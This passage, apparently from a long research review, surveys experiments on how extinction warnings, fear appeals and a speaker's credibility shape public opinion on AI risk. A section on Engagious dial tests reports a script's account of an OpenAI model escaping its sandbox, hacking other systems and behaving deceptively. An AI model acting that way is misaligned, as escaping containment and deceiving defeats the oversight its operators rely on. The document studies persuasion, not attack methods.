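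The result for society is the most reliable, because readers answered the same question both times. On safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, and everyone got them in the same order. Some of the apparent change, or lack of change, could therefore come from the questions. Hou and colleagues also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier ones. Some readers may have guessed the packet's purpose and given gloomier answers to match.

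### Which dangers people find most compelling

The worst result for extinction warnings comes from a study by people who share the fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks.

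In an October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and the least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

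Because this method forces people to choose between messages, it ranks them well but can't show whether any of them works. Even if all six themes moved people to act, one would still come last. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could skew a theme's score. Mental health did badly largely because of one sentence about an AI therapist, and without it the theme scored about average.

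Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by terror management theory, which says that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them or clinging to existing beliefs. Their ranking gives some reason to doubt this, since weapons of mass destruction also imply death on a huge scale but ranked above extinction. The researchers also suggest that people respond less to dangers they can't connect with their own experience. This fits the ranking better, because most people have seen pictures of what such weapons do, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Internet searches also fit this explanation, since searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of prominent warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, amid news of suicides linked to chatbots.

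The foundation's interests could have biased the result in either direction. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had reason to hope such warnings would move others. But a survey in five countries had already led them to identify jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the new test supported that choice.

A study of vivid stories also suggests that people become more concerned when they can picture the harm. 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm such as deepfakes or a dangerous chatbot. Some versions described a single victim and others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but those about one person raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only one set in the future, was about a victim of a nerve agent that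 an AI had designed. A danger that hasn't happened yet can therefore move readers if they can imagine it happening to someone.

Vivid stories may increase people's concern more than their support for policies. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested stories about climate change on 1,654 people and found that they did no better than a factual report at raising support for climate policies or willingness to donate.

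### A threat with a remedy and a threat alone

Research on fear appeals, which is much older than the research on AI, helps explain why confidence in regulation mattered in Roniger's study. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 groups totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who saw it was closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

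The effect was 0.43 when the message said that the recommended action would work or that the audience could carry it out, and 0.21 when it said neither. The usual explanation is that frightened people consider whether the recommended action will protect them. They have a reason to take it if they think it will, but otherwise they stay afraid and may get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. Warning of a threat without offering a remedy could therefore make a speaker less credible as well as less persuasive.

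Fear appeals worked to some extent even when they offered no remedy, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired. In the 21 groups that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The analysis also didn't support terror management theory, since messages that mentioned death still persuaded people, both on the same day and more than two weeks later.

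Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons to test the two kinds of reassurance separately. Messages had an effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour when they included a statement that the remedy works, compared with 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they were capable of taking the action made no difference.

That is fairly good news for people who warn about AI, because they can still argue that a treaty or a regulator would work, even though no reader can stop superintelligence alone. However, the comparison has a weakness, because the messages that promised an effective remedy may have been about problems that really have one. Bigsby and Albarracín's examples include the tetanus vaccine. Nobody has shown that a treaty on superintelligence would hold, and a sceptical audience may not accept a speaker's word for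 it.

Extinction warnings also differ from most fear appeals in what they threaten. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages changed behaviour when they stressed both how bad a danger was and that it could happen to the reader, but had no reliable effect on behaviour when they stressed only how bad it was. An extinction warning describes the worst possible harm, but many people think extinction is improbable or far off. A warning's effect may also depend on its topic. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health, and the average effect for environmental and social topics was only 0.06.

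### Belief, worry, policy support and action

These experiments measured different outcomes, so their findings on whether extinction warnings work can both be correct even though they seem to disagree. Suppose a warning persuades a reader who thought AI could never cause a catastrophe that it just might. Hoes and Gilardi would record that as a success. If Trippenbach and colleagues then asked her which message would make her contact her representative, she could still choose the one about her job.

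| Outcome | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI could cause catastrophe | Extinction warnings raise it modestly, and frightening ones raise it most |
| Worry about AI | Most alarming messages raise it, especially stories about one victim |
| Support for regulation | Frightening and hopeful warnings both raise it, and praise of AI doesn't clearly lower it |
| Support for a pause | A frightening article raises it most, while a single sentence adds little |
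| Intention to act | Warnings raise it slightly, and people find jobs and children more compelling than extinction |
| Action | Almost untested |

Hope probably affects support for regulation and support for a pause differently because the two policies require different sacrifices. A person who expects AI to cure diseases can still support regulating it, since medicines are regulated too. A pause would delay the cures, so she would have to be quite worried to support one. An optimistic speaker may therefore weaken support for a pause without weakening support for regulation.

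Whether people act on their intentions is the hardest part to study. Roniger's frightening and hopeful articles both slightly raised people's intentions to read more about the risks and talk about them within the next six months, but she didn't check whether anyone did. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article reports no result for it. In health research, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

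### What one reading by a paid volunteer can show

Nearly all the AI experiments measured opinions immediately after a single reading. In Hovland and Weiss's study, much of the change in students' opinions produced by trusted sources faded within four weeks, and the effect of a headline about AI may fade faster. But people outside an experiment hear the same warnings for years, and this repetition could make the effects larger. None of these experiments shows whether the effects more often fade or grow.

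No one in these studies read an extinction warning followed by an optimist's rebuttal, or a promise of abundance followed by a warning, although the public usually encounters the two positions this way. Roniger's mixed article combined fear and hope, but both parts accepted that the danger was real, so her results can't show which side would be more persuasive in a debate.

Most participants came from online panels that pay people to answer surveys. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who failed a reading test, and the May 2024 experiment dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. These methods make sense if the aim is to learn how a message affects someone who reads it. But a campaigner also needs to know how many people would read it without being paid, and an extinction warning could attract more of those readers than a message about jobs because it is more startling.

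Several of the researchers also want the public to worry more. That interest matters most when a study's design lets it influence the results, as in a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. After people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson asked people to report how their own views had changed, which invites them to give the answer the material was plainly meant to produce. Hoes and Gilardi compared randomly chosen groups and found shifts of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is a much better guide to the effect of a short warning.

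## Tests of the speaker: experiments, focus groups and live events

A researcher can test whether the speaker matters by giving everyone the same message and changing only the name attached to it, as Hovland and Weiss did with Oppenheimer and Pravda. Few researchers have done this with messages about AI. No published experiment appears to have attributed the same extinction warning to a company head, an academic and a former employee, although much of the public argument is about which of them to believe. The closest evidence comes from one large experiment on a different AI topic, two smaller ones in China, some focus groups that heard warnings from company heads, and several audiences who answered the same questions before and after an article or event.

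### The same news from a scientist or a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two other groups read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland does. In each pair, one group's text attributed the claims to scientists and the other's to a news article, with almost no other change in wording. The fifth group read nothing. The table shows how far the average for each of the other four groups differed from the fifth group's.

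| What people rated, from −100 to 100 | Good news, scientist | Good news, journalist | Bad news, scientist | Bad news, journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |

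The news changed people's views of AI's effect on the environment a good deal, but who reported it made almost no difference. Bad news about energy also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while good news had no clear effect on that view. This could be another case of bad news having more influence than good news, although the bad-news text was about AI in general and the good-news text was mostly about buildings.

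Brodeur and colleagues compared the scientist and journalist versions on 14 outcomes, after both good and bad news. Only one of the 28 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference: good news from scientists did more than good news from journalists to make people prefer an AI-enabled fridge. Chance alone would produce one or two such results. (One sentence in the paper's discussion says that the messenger did matter, but the abstract and results say the opposite, so a "not" is probably missing.)

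The experiment could still have missed a modest difference between the scientist and journalist versions of the good news. Its published margins of error suggest that their true effects on environmental views could differ by about seven points, or about a third of the effect of the good news itself.

Before reading anything, the fifth group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from the news media at 47. This gap made no visible difference to how persuasive the two sources were, which is evidence against the assumption that a more trusted speaker will always change more minds. Brodeur and colleagues planned to check whether the texts worked differently on people with more or less trust in scientists, but left that for later work. They also cite a 2019 study of home heating by Hafner, Elmes and Read, which likewise found that the content of a message mattered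 but the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not.

This result may not carry over to extinction warnings, for several reasons. The texts were full of figures that sounded like research, so readers who distrusted journalists could still assume that the numbers came from scientists. Nobody can support an extinction warning with figures of that kind, and readers who can't judge a claim have more reason to consider who is making it. Neither a scientist nor a journalist has an obvious financial interest in how much electricity AI uses, but the dispute over extinction is largely about speakers who do have such interests. The texts also named no one, and readers associate much less with "a scientist" than with "Elon Musk".

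### Why comparing polls doesn't settle it

When YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in some AI development, 69% supported a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group, changed "more than 1,000" to "some" and also mentioned the opposing view. It estimated support at 51%, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. Because the wording changed in two ways, the 18-point difference can't be attributed to the number of signatories alone.

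But in YouGov's randomised test that spring, 61% of the group that read about the 1,000 leaders supported a pause. That was eight points lower than in the large YouGov poll, where respondents read about the same endorsement, and only a few points higher than in the group that read a plain question. The gap between the two samples was larger than the effect the endorsement seemed to have in the randomised test. Differences in who answers, and when, can easily hide a speaker's effect or be mistaken for one.

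### Two experiments in China

In *Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 102 Chinese students saw made-up social media posts that criticised AI. Half the posts came from accounts that looked expert, and both halves included more and less emotional posts. The emotional posts affected anxiety about AI, including the fear that it might harm humans in pursuit of a goal, whether or not the account looked expert.

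Oddly, students rated AI as more useful and easier to use after reading criticism from expert accounts than after reading criticism from other accounts. Perhaps the experts' criticism reminded them that capable people use AI. The experiment can't show whether executives or academics are more believable, because Liu and colleagues counted both as experts, along with people who regularly recommend AI products.

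The study closest to the missing experiment is also Chinese. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in April 2026 that randomly assigned 635 adults to read a mock post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post was attributed to scientists, AI companies, governments, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. The public description of the data gives no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between any two sources, and former employees weren't among them. Chinese respondents in Edelman's survey trusted chief executives almost as much as scientists, so even a clear result might not apply in America, where the gap is wide.

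### Dial tests of warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei

The most direct evidence on company heads comes from the research firm Engagious, which ran dial tests in July and August 2026. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to show how much they approve of a message as they hear it. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard a script in favour of AI safety rules and an opposing, optimistic script.

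In July the safety script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies building AI, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This is the best available hint that some people, but not all, find a warning from company heads more credible because it goes against the speakers' own interests.

Conservatives may have resisted the warning because they disliked one of the three men, distrusted technology executives in general, or suspected a sales pitch. They may also have been less worried to begin with, as conservatives were in YouGov's September poll, and so less open to a warning from anyone. The script presented the three men together, so the test can't show whether one of them put listeners off. The test also had no version in which an academic or a former employee gave the warning.

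For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. According to the script, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The new script was much more persuasive, and people who had dismissed future dangers as fearmongering now found them plausible.

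This fits the theory of source credibility well. A listener who hears Altman warn about AI has to decide why he is saying it. Motives matter less when someone describes what an AI has already done, though the listener still has to believe the account. Such an account also gives people something to picture, which helped in the message experiments.

However, other things besides the executives changed between July and August. Engagious replaced the script's argument that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which did better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. That admission alone may have made some sceptics less resistant. The full details of the incident had also only recently come out, so even people who hadn't heard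 of it may have seen more worrying news about AI in general. If different people took part in August, they may have been easier to persuade.

To separate these causes, the firm would have had to play both versions of the script to randomly chosen groups in the same week. The published summary also doesn't include scores or the number of participants. Focus groups are usually small, and their members hear each other's opinions, so "fairly convincing" is a researcher's judgment and can't be compared with estimates from an experiment.

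The optimistic script did poorly. Participants didn't believe its claims about rapid improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy, and they didn't think AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Yet in surveys, most Americans say that AI could relieve suffering and that curing disease is a good reason to develop it. People may accept the promise in general terms but doubt it when they hear the details. The script may also have been weaker than one an optimist would have written. Engagious calls it the "opposition" script, which suggests that the firm was mainly trying to improve the case for safety rules.

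People supported regulation despite their doubts about the executives. In the July groups, participants backed six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for crises, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for these policies may not need the audience to trust Altman or anyone else about extinction.

### News items and trust in the outlet

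The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of extinction risks, ran some of the earliest tests of real warnings. In December 2022 it showed ten articles and videos to 500 American and Dutch people, with 50 people seeing each item. It reported that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

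The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the warning and how much from answering twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Participants also didn't hear the other side. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and unlike the audience at a public talk, they hadn't chosen the topic. But a commenter on the study pointed out that Prolific's American members lean left, and the dial tests suggest that liberals and conservatives respond differently to some warnings.

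In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and asked whether they trusted the outlet. It counted a participant's awareness as raised if, after the item, they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. Awareness rose for 52% of those who read an article in The Economist, 48% of those who saw items from CNN, CNBC or Time (an article by Yudkowsky), and about 30% of those who saw an item from Fox News. More than 80% of participants had some trust in each of the first four outlets, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox. The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets are more effective, though it asked for more data.

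The data don't support that conclusion very well. With only 50 people per item, the best and worst of seven equally effective items would typically differ by about 19 points by chance alone, and the actual gap was about 22. Other measures also didn't fit the pattern. The Fox video raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by about eight points, as much as The Economist's article did. Of the two articles published in Time, Yudkowsky's raised the estimate by 11 points, while Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy's raised it by about four. If that difference is real, trust in Time can't explain it.

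The outlet, speaker and argument also changed together from item to item. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, a companion report, lists the CNN item as an interview with Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, and the CNBC item as one with Gary Marcus, a New York University professor. A viewer who became more worried after the CNN interview could have been responding to CNN, to Russell or to what he said. Showing the same interview with different network logos would have tested trust in the outlet separately.

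### An evening with Nate Soares at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard where Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes, and then took questions. In surveys before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 people who completed both surveys.

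The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Those who said they had known less about the subject changed their estimates most.

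| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing at all.) The result for experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be chance. The pattern among the others is clearer, and it makes sense that an argument has most effect on people hearing it for the first time. But people rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, so some who had just changed their minds may have felt that they had known little before.

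The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. People who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are mostly interested already, and some will have admired the speaker. The 40 people who answered only the first survey are also a problem, because anyone who left early unimpressed would be among them.

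Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and say people may have felt pressure to report more worry after such a talk, even anonymously. They count the audience's increased confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs, but people who wanted to please the speaker might have reported more confidence too. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Kestin put counterarguments to him, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Most audiences in these studies heard fewer counterarguments, but nobody was on stage to argue that Soares was wrong.

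Some newcomers raised their estimates after an hour with Soares, but the event had no second speaker to compare him with. It can't show whether they would have raised their estimates more after hearing Hinton, or just as much after reading the same argument without a name attached.

### Audience votes at debates

At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed with Bengio and Tegmark. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

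The swing is too small to show that they were more persuasive. If one in ten people on each side had switched, agreement would have fallen from 67% to about 64% even if neither team was more persuasive, because the larger side had more people to lose. The voting system also broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. An early count showed 61% agreeing. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, notes that nobody knows how many people replied. Those who did may have had the strongest feelings.

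Von Wendt, who thinks the risk is serious and expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, suspects that undecided listeners sided with LeCun because he looked like the moderate on stage. Mitchell dismissed the danger completely, while LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible and said people would keep it under control. Von Wendt calls this explanation highly speculative, and one debate can't test it. Still, a speaker's credibility may depend on who else is talking, and experiments with a single speaker can't detect that effect.

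In an older debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence", the live and online audiences reached opposite results. According to VICE's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence*, 30% of the live audience supported the motion at the start, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. By the end, 59% supported it, while about 60% of online voters opposed it. Both audiences could hear the same speakers and arguments, so the difference probably came from who was voting and how. The live result fits the optimistic script's poor showing in the dial tests, but debates held before today's AI systems are weak evidence about opinion now.

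People at both debates had chosen to attend, and neither debate had a control group. Even a large, reliable swing in opinion would not have shown whether the speaker's credibility mattered, because each speaker made different arguments. A listener persuaded by LeCun may have trusted him more or thought he had better arguments.

### An experiment that would separate the speaker from the message

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could write one extinction warning and one promise of abundance, similar in length and tone. Each would have four versions, attributed to the head of an AI company, a university scientist, an employee who had resigned, or no one. Eight groups would each read one version, and a ninth would read something unrelated. The unsigned versions would provide the neutral comparison that Hovland and Weiss lacked, and would show whether an executive's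 name weakens a warning or a scientist's name strengthens it.

For the warning, researchers could use real speakers without deceiving anyone. Altman and Hinton both signed the same sentence in 2023, so it can truthfully be attributed to either of them. Hinton could also be truthfully described as a prize-winning academic in one version and as a man who left Google to speak freely in another, which would vary the speaker's role without changing the speaker. But participants may already have opinions about famous people, as the answers about Musk showed, and no single promise of abundance has such a range of signatories. Invented speakers described only by their jobs would test both messages more cleanly, provided the researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

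After reading, participants would estimate the chances of extinction and of large benefits on a scale from 0 to 100, and say which policies they support. They would then identify the speaker, rate his knowledge and honesty, and say why they think he made the statement. These questions would follow the estimates because asking about motives first would make participants suspicious. A second survey four weeks later would show whether any effect of the speaker had faded, as it did at Yale.

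The sample size depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists. Each group then needs about 15.7/d² people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.2, conventionally called small, Brodeur and colleagues calculated 394 people per group. The last column uses their allowance for losing 15% of participants to inattention.

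| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | People per group | People to recruit for nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 176 | about 1,900 |
| 0.2 | 394 | about 4,200 |
| 0.1 | 1,571 | about 16,600 |

The last row may be the realistic one. In the experiment on AI and the environment, the good news itself moved opinion by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. If changing the speaker made such a message a quarter more or less effective, the difference would be about 0.1. Researchers could recruit fewer people by also asking for their opinions beforehand, since much of the variation in later answers comes from what people already thought. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, the experiment would need about half as many people. Hou and colleagues combined random assignment with before-and-after questions, but some of their questions differed between the two rounds, and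 in a new experiment they would have to be identical.

Comparing all three named speakers with each other takes three tests per message, which makes a false positive more likely, and the stricter threshold that guards against this requires about a third more people per group. Testing whether the speaker matters more for warnings than for promises requires about twice as many, because it compares two differences and each has its own error. Even so, paying 16,600 people the 75 cents each that Brodeur and colleagues offered would cost about $12,500 before the survey company's fees.

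Researchers could also test perceived motive by splitting the group given the company head's warning, telling some people that the warning had hurt his business and others that it had helped. If neither group responded differently from people given the unsigned warning, the researchers would have to check that people had noticed who was speaking before concluding that the speaker doesn't matter.

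## What research on climate, health and other risks adds

Researchers have tested what makes people believe a climate scientist far more often than what makes them believe someone who talks about AI. Their experiments have varied whether the scientist campaigns or follows his own advice, and how hopeful he sounds. Studies of drug trials add evidence about the effect of money, and studies of tornado warnings add evidence about the effect of false alarms. These results apply only partly to AI. Climate scientists largely agree about the cause of the problem, and many people have already lived through the kind of heat waves they predicted. Also, some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the heads of companies building it, while oil company heads are not the main source of climate warnings.

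### What people doubt about scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low, but people rated some of scientists' traits higher than others.

| Trait | Average score (1–5) | What people said about scientists |
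|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think they are qualified to do high-impact research |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% think most are honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% think most are concerned about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% think they pay attention to others' views |

Only 11% called most scientists dishonest, while 31% chose the midpoint, so more people were unsure of scientists' honesty than suspicious of it. Americans also rate AI scientists' competence well above their trustworthiness. If this pattern holds for the dispute over extinction, few people doubt Hinton's competence, which is what his prizes attest to. Evidence that he is honest, or that he listens to his critics, might do more for his credibility.

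However, the questionnaire described scientists as people who study nature, medicine, physics, economics, history and psychology, and it didn't mention companies, so respondents probably weren't picturing an engineer at OpenAI.

People also rated what they wanted scientists to work on, putting public health first, at 4.49 out of 5, and military technology last, at 3.10. Optimists who promise cures are therefore offering what people most want from science. A re-analysis of the 68-country data, *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), found that trust in scientists was much more closely associated with seeing benefits from science than with sex, age, income or politics. This may not help the optimists much, because people who already trust scientists are also more willing to believe in the benefits.

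### Scientists who take sides

Worldwide, only 23% of people disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. But people who accept advocacy in general may still object to it from a particular scientist, so John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment in the summer of 2014, published in 2017. The sample was 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Participants read a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to a call for a specific policy.

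Participants found Dr Wilson as credible when he called for action, or for limits on emissions from coal plants, as when he reported evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes that loss as slight. One of the researchers cautions in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust* that participants saw only the post, not the interview, and rated all the versions as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Dr Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

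Later experiments tested stronger forms of activism. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) had 491 Americans read profiles of a scientist who attended rallies and another who gave public lectures. In a second experiment, 636 people read about a scientist arrested at a railway blockade and another who taught and organised lectures. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore drilling. In some versions a scientist endorsed the protest, in others he joined it, and the rest mentioned no scientist.

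| What the scientist did | Compared with | Effect on the scientist's standing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called for limits on coal plants | Reporting evidence | No noticeable change | Kotcher's team, in The Conversation |
| Called for new nuclear plants | Reporting evidence | Slightly less credible | Kotcher's team, in Eos |
| Attended rallies and wrote to politicians | Giving public lectures | Competence down 0.15 standard deviations | Thürmer and colleagues |
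| Blockaded a railway and got arrested | Teaching | Expertise down 0.63, credibility of findings down 0.54 | Thürmer and colleagues |
| Joined a protest | Endorsing it | No fall in credibility, though the evidence is weak | Dablander and colleagues |

The results in the last two rows seem to conflict, perhaps because the studies made different comparisons. A scientist who endorses a protest has already taken a side, so joining it may do little more harm to his credibility. Thürmer and colleagues also showed every participant both scientists, which encourages people to rate one lower than the other. That may explain why the arrest lowered trust in the scientist's whole field by 0.25 standard deviations, while Dablander and colleagues found no such damage, even compared with the article that mentioned no scientist. Thürmer and colleagues call the harm from activism "small but reliable", which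 understates the results of their second experiment, where ratings of expertise and credibility fell by more than half a standard deviation.

Reading about a scientist at the protest didn't change people's views on offshore drilling, either. In Thürmer and colleagues' second experiment, people reported weaker intentions to save energy or buy sustainable products after reading about the arrested scientist than after reading about the teacher.

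The nuclear result suggests that scientists lose credibility for advocating something unpopular or controversial, not simply for advocating. Most Americans want AI development to slow down, so an academic who calls for that should lose little credibility. One who wants to stop development may lose more. But most people who read Dr Wilson's post had no reason to think other climate scientists disputed his facts, whereas an academic who wants a treaty against superintelligence relies on a prediction that many colleagues reject. Listeners may suspect that the academic's politics shaped the prediction.

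### Warning about a danger while adding to it

The nearest parallel to an executive who warns about AI while building it is a climate researcher who tells people to save energy but uses a lot of it himself. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by such a researcher. He had over 150 publications, advised the audience to fly less and use less energy at home, and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. After the talk, someone asked how much energy he used at home. In one version, he had a modest house, efficient appliances and green electricity. In the other, he had a large house and a high energy bill, and had not yet changed anything.

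Wasteful conduct badly damaged the researcher's credibility. On a scale from −1 to +1, it averaged 0.51 when he was frugal and 0.07 when he was wasteful. In the team's 2016 study, the averages were 0.55 and 0.00. Some of the drop was almost automatic, because two of the six statements in the scale were about whether his behaviour matched his advice and whether he had good reasons for it. Support for his policies is a better test, and it fell modestly, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the fall was 0.07 and could have been due to chance.

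Attari and colleagues also report that in 2016 the share of people who intended to save energy at home ranged from under 30% to nearly 90%, depending on how credible they found the researcher. That range doesn't measure the effect of credibility, because people who dislike being told to save energy may find anyone who gives that advice less credible.

A climate researcher could regain credibility by changing his behaviour. In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, some read that he had once flown all over the world or run a large, wasteful house but had since cut back. They found him about as credible as people in the 2016 study had found a researcher with a small carbon footprint. Partial changes, such as using efficient light bulbs and turning down the thermostat, restored his credibility about as well as moving to a smaller house with solar panels.

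According to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, audiences reacted more to the researcher's energy use at home than to his flying, although flying contributed much more to his carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excuse flying because the job requires it.

If audiences judge AI speakers the same way, people who have left an AI company should regain most of the credibility they lost by working there. Executives might get credit for partial steps, as Anthropic did when Slingshot's respondents heard that it had refused some military uses. Executives can also say that they must build advanced AI to learn how to make it safe, an excuse like the one for flying. How much the speaker's conduct weakens a warning may depend on how many listeners accept that excuse, and nobody seems to have measured this.

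In other ways an AI executive is in a worse position than a climate researcher. A researcher's home energy use has no measurable effect on the climate, but the head of a leading AI company could, by his own account, be helping to cause the catastrophe he warns about, and he is getting rich from the work. Listeners who distrust a climate researcher can also check his claims against those of thousands of colleagues who agree with him. They have no such consensus to consult on AI, so their doubts about an executive may spread more easily to his claims.

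The carbon experiments don't show whether that happens. They measured support for the researcher's policies and people's plans to save energy. Attari and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought climate change was happening, but they used the answers to explain other opinions and didn't test whether a wasteful researcher made the problem seem less real. A listener could ignore Musk's advice about AI rules because he builds AI, and still believe him about the danger.

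### Who pays for the research

Financial interest is the other common reason to doubt a speaker, and some of the clearest evidence on it comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, some well designed and some not. Each summary listed the funder as a drug company or the government's National Institutes of Health, or listed no funder. Doctors thought the company-funded trials were less rigorous, and the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were with government funding. Disclosing company funding led them to discount even the well-designed trials.

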